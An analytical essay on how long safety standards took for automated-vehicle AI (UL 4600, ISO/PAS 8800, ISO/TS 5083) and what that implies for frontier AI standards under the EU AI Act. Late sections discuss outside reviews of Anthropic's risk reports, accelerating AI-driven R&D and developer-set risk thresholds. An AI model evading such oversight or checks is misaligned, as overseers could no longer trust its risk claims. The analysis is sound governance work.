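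Gatik, which was preparing driverless delivery lorries, made the clearest public attempt to show conformity with UL 4600. In October 2024 it hired TÜV SÜD and Edge Case Research to confirm that its safety case met the standard, according to Fleet Maintenance's *Gatik enlists Edge Case Research and TÜV SÜD to assess safety case* (2024). Edge Case's chief technology officer had written the original proposal for UL 4600, so the company was not a neutral choice.

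Six months later Gatik announced progress on two parts of the assessment, its approach to the safety case and to functional safety. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that TÜV SÜD found the approach met the requirements of TÜV SÜD's own framework. Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* lists compliance with UL 4600 as a separate item. In its original headline, Gatik called the work "independent validation" and an "audit". Gatik (2025) later corrected these terms to "independent assessment" and "review", so the original headline was not proof of conformity.

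### What the certificates cover

Certification to ISO/PAS 8800 began within five months of its publication. In April 2025 the German testing company DEKRA certified a development process at MUNIK (2025), an automotive safety firm. The carmaker Geely followed in August. SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) reports that the auditors found Geely's "newly established safety process architecture" fully compliant. A year later TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified the management processes at the research and development centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese state-owned carmaker.

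A process certificate is evidence that a company has procedures for gathering data, testing models and approving changes. It is only weak evidence of how well a particular detector works, and a carmaker could get one before training any models under the new procedures.

The first product certificate, in March 2026, went to Synopsys, which licenses chip designs to other companies. According to Suriyanarayanan (2026), in *World First*, the certificate covers a component that protects data on the car's internal network. She argues, correctly, that a vehicle can react wrongly if its sensor data arrives late or altered. But engineers can specify an encryption circuit completely and test it against the specification, which they cannot do with a pedestrian detector.

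SGS-TÜV Saar issued both the Geely and Synopsys certificates, and its experts helped write ISO/PAS 8800. Those experts presumably know the text well, but the company earns money if carmakers come to value the certificate.

There appears to be no public UL 4600 certificate for any vehicle's safety case. The certificates easiest to find are for individuals. UL offers a four-day course and a two-hour exam, and those who pass become "UL Certified Autonomy Safety Professionals".

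Governments have mostly recommended the standards. Beuse (2022) told Congress in *Testimony of Nat Beuse* that the US Department of Transportation's 2017 guidance listed three standards for developers of automated driving systems to consider, while its 2021 plan listed 20. Developers still did not have to follow any of them. China's draft rule for driver assistance goes further by referring to the national versions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

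### Testing a battery model with faulty inputs

Two research papers give a better idea of what applying ISO/PAS 8800 involves. Skoglund and colleagues, who proposed the "safety cage" for a model that estimates a car battery's charge, also tested how faulty inputs affect such a model. They used a neural network, trained by other researchers, that estimates the remaining charge from 300 successive measurements of voltage, current and temperature. In each test, they took one of the 64 bits that store each value of one input, fixed it at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery, and compared the model's estimates with those it made from correct data. They tried both settings for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three inputs, 372 combinations in all.

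Some faults had no effect until the battery was fairly empty, so a test on a full battery would have missed them. The program scales every measurement to between 0 and 1. If a certain bit is stuck at 1, a scaled voltage of 0.6 stays the same but 0.4 becomes 1.6. This fault had no effect until the charge fell to about 44%, then caused large errors. A simple range check could reject 1.6, but other stuck bits turn a measurement into almost zero, which is within the range.

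A fault's effect was also hard to predict from the size of the error in the data. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature readings most, yet temperature faults changed the model's estimates least and voltage faults changed them most. Skoglund and colleagues suggest that the model weights its inputs in a way that engineers can't see. An engineer who ranked the sensors by how badly a fault corrupts their data would therefore have protected the temperature sensor first instead of the voltage sensor.

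The experiment is only a small part of a safety argument. Estimates that are too low are the most dangerous, but both of the researchers' error measures treat low and high estimates alike, so the published results don't show how often a fault was dangerous. The training data covered six discharge cycles and no charging. The researchers left testing of the safety cage for later, although their design relies on it to catch the worst errors.

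### Nine requirements for hands-off driving

Abbaspour and colleagues start instead with a requirement on the whole vehicle. A car that offers hands-off steering must use several kinds of sensor to confirm that it is on a road where the feature is allowed. From this they derive nine requirements for the perception software, using the sources that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends, such as safety properties, safety analysis and known weaknesses.

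Many of the nine are specific. Accuracy must not fall by 1% or more when the satellite position is wrong by 5 metres, or differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural roads. If the software's confidence that it is on a permitted road drops below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow within a tenth of a second.

The numbers are hard to justify. Abbaspour and colleagues propose measuring the remaining risk in tests, comparing it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightening the requirements if the risk is too high, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. But showing with 95% confidence that a car meets that target takes about three million kilometres of driving without an event, and the paper reports no such tests.

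One of the requirements could even cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. If the car's estimated position drifts more than 3 metres from the map within 30 seconds, the car must alert the driver and slow to 10 kilometres per hour until the software has corrected itself. A team working only on the AI component might not notice this hazard, because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the analysis of vehicle-level hazards to the older standards.

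### Cars already under development

A company can adopt every new standard without applying them to its current products. ISO/TS 5083 does not apply to any automated driving system, or related element, that was in operation or under development before the specification came out in April 2025. The working draft for the third edition of ISO 26262 has a similar clause, but adds that a company changing an existing system should tailor the safety process to the change.

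Suppose a carmaker starts developing a Level 3 platform in 2023, puts the first car on sale in 2027 and sells the last one in December 2031.

| Document | Publication | The platform at that time | Does the document apply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | Under development | No |
| ISO 26262, third edition | June 2028 to April 2029 (estimate) | On sale | Only to alterations |
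| ISO 8800, Parts 1 and 2 | October 2029 (estimate) | On sale | No, if ISO includes a similar exemption |

The carmaker would sell its last exempt car 80 months after ISO published ISO/TS 5083. If the buyer kept the car for 12 years, it would be on the road until the end of 2043.

A project that began just after April 2025 would have no exemption. Mobileye puts the time between a first meeting and a car in production at five to seven years, which suggests that such a project's cars would reach buyers between 2030 and 2032. The exemption could therefore add 60 to 84 months to the 54 that passed between Waymo's public opening and the specification, or less for a company that develops its vehicles faster. ISO is already revising ISO/TS 5083, and if the second edition repeats the exemption, a project begun in 2026 will be exempt from whatever the revision adds.

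If the carmaker in the example starts work on an entirely new detector in 2029 and sends it to existing cars by download in 2030, ISO/TS 5083 arguably applies to the detector because it was not under development in April 2025, even though the rest of the car is exempt. If the carmaker instead retrains the old detector, it could argue that the element dates from 2023. The rule on alterations in the ISO 26262 draft deals with such updates better in principle, but the carmaker still has to judge how large an alteration the retraining was.

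There are good reasons to exempt older systems. These standards require evidence from the design stage onwards, and a hazard analysis done late could force a redesign after suppliers have begun making parts. But a carmaker can still apply the standard to an exempt system voluntarily, and a customer can demand this in a contract.

### Why companies adopt a standard or hold back

Liability gives companies a reason to follow the standards, but also a reason to say little about doing so. TÜV Rheinland, which sells audits, says that evidence structured according to ISO/PAS 8800 may be relevant to product liability and type approval. But if a company had publicly claimed conformity and a lawyer found one unmet clause after a crash, the claim would count against the company. A company that says only that its work is "consistent with" the standard makes a claim that is much harder to disprove.

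Suppliers and taxi companies probably differ in large part because they have different customers. Synopsys gives its buyers a safety manual, an assurance argument and the assessment report, which the buyers can use in their own safety work. Suriyanarayanan describes the certificate as a competitive advantage that also reduces certification work further down the supply chain. Waymo runs its own taxi service, so it has less need to give such documents to a buyer.

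Cost also affects whether companies use the standards. UL says the public can read UL 4600 online for free, while ISO sells licences, and a company that buys an audit against ISO/TS 5083 needs its own licence in addition to the auditor's. These expenses are probably small compared with the cost of gathering the evidence. Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering that "anybody who picks up UL 4600 has work to do".

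Use of the standards is hard to measure because safety cases and supply contracts are usually private. There appears to be no published survey of how many engineering teams use UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800. A Gatik representative quoted in FreightWaves' *Independent safety review advances Gatik toward driverless truck deployment* called what companies deploy a "big gray area". Public announcements are also a biased sample, because companies have little reason to publicise audits they failed. Developers could make their claims much easier to check, without revealing their designs, by publishing which edition of a standard they applied, the software version, the clauses they left out and the name of the assessor.

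## What the car case can and cannot predict for frontier AI

If frontier AI followed the same timeline as cars, starting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the first optional guidance would come in February 2026 and the first requirements for training data in January 2032. Guidance came at least seven months earlier than that, because Europe had a code of practice for the most capable models by July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. A full standard for assuring the models themselves could still take until the early 2030s, because the European Commission had not requested one by October 2026.

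### Adding the car delays to ChatGPT's release

| Delay in the car record | Same delay after ChatGPT | New GPT generations by then | OpenAI and Anthropic releases by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39 months, from Autopilot to optional guidance on training | February 2026 | 2 | Just over 30 |
| 54 months, from Waymo's public opening to ISO/TS 5083 | May 2027 | 3 | About 57 |
| 110 months, from Autopilot to requirements for training data | January 2032 | 7 | About 150 |

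A generation here means a new whole number in OpenAI's main series. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in September 2026, and the table is based on the assumption that the latest gap, 13 months, continues. The last column starts from a count of 44 models released between ChatGPT and 22 September 2026, which comes from a viral post reported in 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese technology article. According to the post, the average gap between releases was 73 days in 2023 and 18 days in 2026, and the later entries are based on the assumption that it stays at 18.

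Segreto's *The Release Clock* found a similar trend across seven companies, which released 8 flagship models in 2023, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026.

The predicted dates for frontier AI also depend on the starting event. ChatGPT resembles Autopilot because both brought an existing technology to a much larger public. Counting instead from GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, would move every date 30 months earlier and put requirements for training data in July 2029.

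Release counts exaggerate how much a committee has to keep up with, since many releases are small improvements. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that more frequent releases can be mistaken for faster progress. Its index of model capabilities is a better measure. On that index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, models would gain about 45 points in the 39 months that ISO spent drafting ISO/PAS 8800, more than four times the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 and its o3 of April 2025.

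Progress may also be speeding up. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. Its central estimate, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If the doubling lasted, as much progress would happen during a 39-month drafting period as in 78 months at the old pace.

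That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, which would make 39 months equivalent to about 55 at the old pace. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

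### What exists four years after ChatGPT

| Document | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Type | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's frontier safety framework | September 2023 | 10 | Company policy | In use, with outside reviews in 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI | December 2023 | 13 | Full International Standard | In use, now also in German |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | 32 | Requirements for companies that sign | In use; the Commission published a report on interpreting it in October 2026 |
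| EN 18286 on quality management | July 2026 | 44 | Full European Standard | In legal effect since October 2026 |
| Other standards for high-risk AI under the AI Act | None | At least 49 | Full European Standards | In development |
| EU standard for general-purpose models | None | At least 49 | Full European Standard | No request from the Commission by October 2026 |

In a frontier safety framework, a company names dangerous capabilities and says what it will do if a model reaches them. The company writes the framework and can change it whenever it likes, so the framework is more like Waymo's own safety methodology than like anything ISO publishes.

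ISO/IEC 42001 is a full standard and came out very early, but it covers how an organisation manages AI (Dr. Datenschutz, *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*). Conforming to it is only weak evidence that any particular model is safe, as with the process certificates for ISO/PAS 8800. ISO almost certainly began work on the standard before ChatGPT existed, since the ballots and comment period alone take about nine months at their default lengths. The 13 months between ChatGPT's release and the standard's publication therefore don't show how fast a committee can respond to frontier AI.

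The Code of Practice is the best evidence that frontier AI can get rules faster than cars did. It is voluntary, but a company that signs accepts specific commitments, including writing a safety and security framework. Anthropic had written such a framework by choice in 2023, and within 22 months doing so became a commitment for every signatory to the Code's safety chapter. The carmakers' 2019 white paper took 69 months to become a specification with requirements. The Code had a legal deadline, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and it did not need a vote by national standards bodies.

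The Code's commitments are mostly goals, and some need explaining. For example, one measure requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that measure and adds a checklist. The paper came out 15 months after the Code, and by then OpenAI had released two more generations of GPT.

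The formal standards have moved much more slowly. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed the original April 2025 deadline and a second one in August 2025.

EN 18286 was the first standard to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it sets requirements for the quality management system of any organisation that provides AI systems. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards, and Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October, 41 months after the Commission's request. ISO needed a similar 39 months for ISO/PAS 8800. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers the organisation more than the model. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) says that companies already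 using ISO/IEC 42001 can map their management system to the AI Act's duties.

The missing standards then helped delay the law. In June 2026 the EU approved changes to the AI Act (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The changes moved the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline lists the late standards as one reason. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

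The car record hardly shows the risk that late standards will keep a law from taking effect. Vehicle regulators wrote rules for whole vehicles without waiting for ISO to finish its work on learned components. But the EU planned its AI law around standards that did not exist yet, so when the standards committee ran late, the duties for high-risk systems lacked detail and were not in effect.

### A revised forecast

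The Commission points companies to the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, which is a standard the EU has recognised in its Official Journal. But only a harmonised standard gives a company the legal presumption that it complies with the Act. If the Commission requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took 41 months, as it did for EN 18286, the standard would take effect in June 2030, 91 months after ChatGPT's release.

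That is probably optimistic, because EN 18286 was the first of its group to be finished and the others are still in development. A further delay of 19 months would move the date to January 2032, the same date that the longest car delay, 110 months, gives. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that a delay that long is realistic for a full standard.

A private panel could be faster. UL 4600 took 24 months from the first conversation to publication, so a similar panel that started in January 2027 could publish requirements for frontier models in January 2029. Such a standard would have no legal force in Europe unless a law or regulator referred to it.

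Pressure for openness may also affect how long AI standards take. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026) called for more transparency in how the standards bodies work. That could give outsiders more influence than they had over ISO's vehicle standards, but answering more objections could delay the AI standards.

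### Testing the comparison with cars

| Feature | Cars | Frontier AI | Likely effect on the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Committee and safety culture | A long-established committee and an existing functional safety standard | Newer committees and less experience of safety engineering | Longer |
| Approval before sale | Required in many countries | Mostly absent | Longer |
| Bounded task | Driving in stated conditions | Almost any task on a computer | Longer |
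| Countable harms | Crashes and missed pedestrians | Some harms are new, rare or deliberate | Longer for numerical limits |
| Product cycle | Years | Months | Text dates sooner, but new products adopt it sooner |
| Number of developers | Dozens of carmakers and suppliers | Few companies at the very front | Shorter |
| General-purpose use | The carmaker knows what the component is for | The developer cannot foresee most uses | Longer |
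| AI help in drafting | Little during most of the record | Widely available | Shorter |

After Autopilot's release, ISO took 71 months to start drafting ISO/PAS 8800 and another 39 to finish it, 110 months in total. The features in the table affect these two periods differently.

Requiring approval before sale mainly affects how long standards take. A carmaker that needs approval has a reason to want rules, whereas an AI company can usually release a model without them. The EU partly replaced that incentive with a law, which the Commission proposed in 2021. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI only six months after ChatGPT's release, but the process had started before then. For general-purpose models, the wait had already reached 47 months in October 2026, about two-thirds of ISO's 71 months.

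Standards are harder to draft when the task isn't clearly defined. The stop-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800 starts from a limit on missed signs, a known camera and a list of weather conditions. A general-purpose model has no comparable list, because one customer may use it to write software and another to answer medical questions, and each use needs its own definition of a failure. Even a single risk can be hard to define. Lorica notes, for example, that METR's findings raise the question of what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

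One advantage of counting failures in AI models rather than cars is that a developer can run the trials automatically. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and a car fleet would have to meet three million pedestrians to complete them. But a malicious user may search for inputs that a language model's tests missed, which pedestrians don't do with a car's detector.

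Tests also become too easy quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the leading model scored 0.37%, according to 新智元. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. ISO's default ballots and comment period take 38 weeks, so a committee that had written this test into a draft in March would still have been voting on the draft when the test stopped being difficult.

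Agreement should be easier with few developers, as it was for the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium with its ten core members. But the number depends on which developers count as frontier. 新智元 counts at least 28 flagship releases from ten Chinese developers between January and 22 September 2026. The leading companies hold the evidence a standards committee would need, but their competitors would sit on that committee. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to withhold information that could accelerate other developers.

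AI could shorten drafting by comparing comments, finding contradictions and proposing text. Even if it eliminated the writing time in a 39-month project, default ballots would still take about nine months. AI also speeds up the technology the committee is trying to describe. If drafting and model progress both became twice as fast, the finished standard would be just as far behind the models.

Once published, a standard could take effect faster for frontier AI than for cars, because AI models are replaced sooner. The example Level 3 car could stay exempt from ISO/TS 5083 until its last sale, 80 months after the specification came out. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for 14 October, less than six months later. A new standard for AI models could therefore apply to most models in use within a year, even if it exempted every model already on the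 market.

### For and against borrowing safety cases

The Commission's report on the Code says its measures on responsibility reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries. Joyce and colleagues go further and suggest other industries could use ISO/PAS 8800 itself for now. The safety case is probably the most useful part to borrow, because its goals can stay the same when the technology changes.

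Chen and colleagues doubted that standards alone could justify even end-to-end driving, a much narrower task than a frontier model's. Feakins and colleagues found little on value alignment in ISO/PAS 8800. A carmaker can also add a radar or limit the roads on which a system drives, but a developer whose customers use a model for all kinds of tasks has fewer such options.

Safety cases for AI models are also at an early stage. METR (2025) planned to begin work only in 2026 on safety cases for alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend). The closest practical test so far is METR's review of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose low risk.

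METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that its argument did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A written argument is meant to expose weaknesses like these, but under UL 4600 a developer could have kept both the argument and the criticism private.

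A careful outside assessment can also be out of date when it appears, unless the assessor works alongside the developer and reports before each release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August report that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing, and Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

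It also matters who decides whether a company has crossed its own threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can make that judgment, but the company wrote the threshold and can change it. UL 4600 has the same weakness, since the developer defines acceptable risk. Borrowing the safety case without an outside limit on risk would bring that weakness into frontier AI.

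### How little one industry can show

The car record contains many delays, but they all come from one industry. The same ISO subcommittee wrote most of the documents, and many of the same companies supplied the experts. If that subcommittee was unusually slow or careful, every ISO figure in the record reflects it. China's standards come from a different government but cover the same technology.

Suppose researchers had measured the same kind of delay in *n* industries, and the delay for frontier AI was equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking from shortest to longest. The chance that it would fall between the shortest and longest measured delays would be (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is 80% for nine industries. With only one industry, there is no range, just an even chance that frontier AI will take longer than cars did. Even this prediction is probably too strong, because frontier AI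 differs from cars on the features in the table above in ways that should affect the delay.

Cybersecurity is a useful comparison because products and threats change quickly and attackers look for weaknesses. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard for that law, which covers the security of digital products, came out on 18 November 2026. That was 24 months after the EU published the law. EN 18286 also came out 24 months after the EU published the AI Act. Two cases prove little, but part of the delay may come from European procedure rather than from AI.

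Studying medical imaging software would help separate the effect of machine learning from that of general-purpose use, because the software contains trained models but performs a bounded task and often needs approval before sale. Aviation has an even stronger safety culture than the car industry, so a long delay there would suggest that trained models are hard to standardise even for experienced committees. Studying credit scoring would test whether standards come faster when a company can easily count its model's errors and a regulator already supervises the company.

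Researchers would have to choose these cases before looking at their dates, and measure the delay in each between the same kinds of starting and ending events. They would also need to include technologies that never got a standard, because leaving those out would make the typical delay look shorter than it is.
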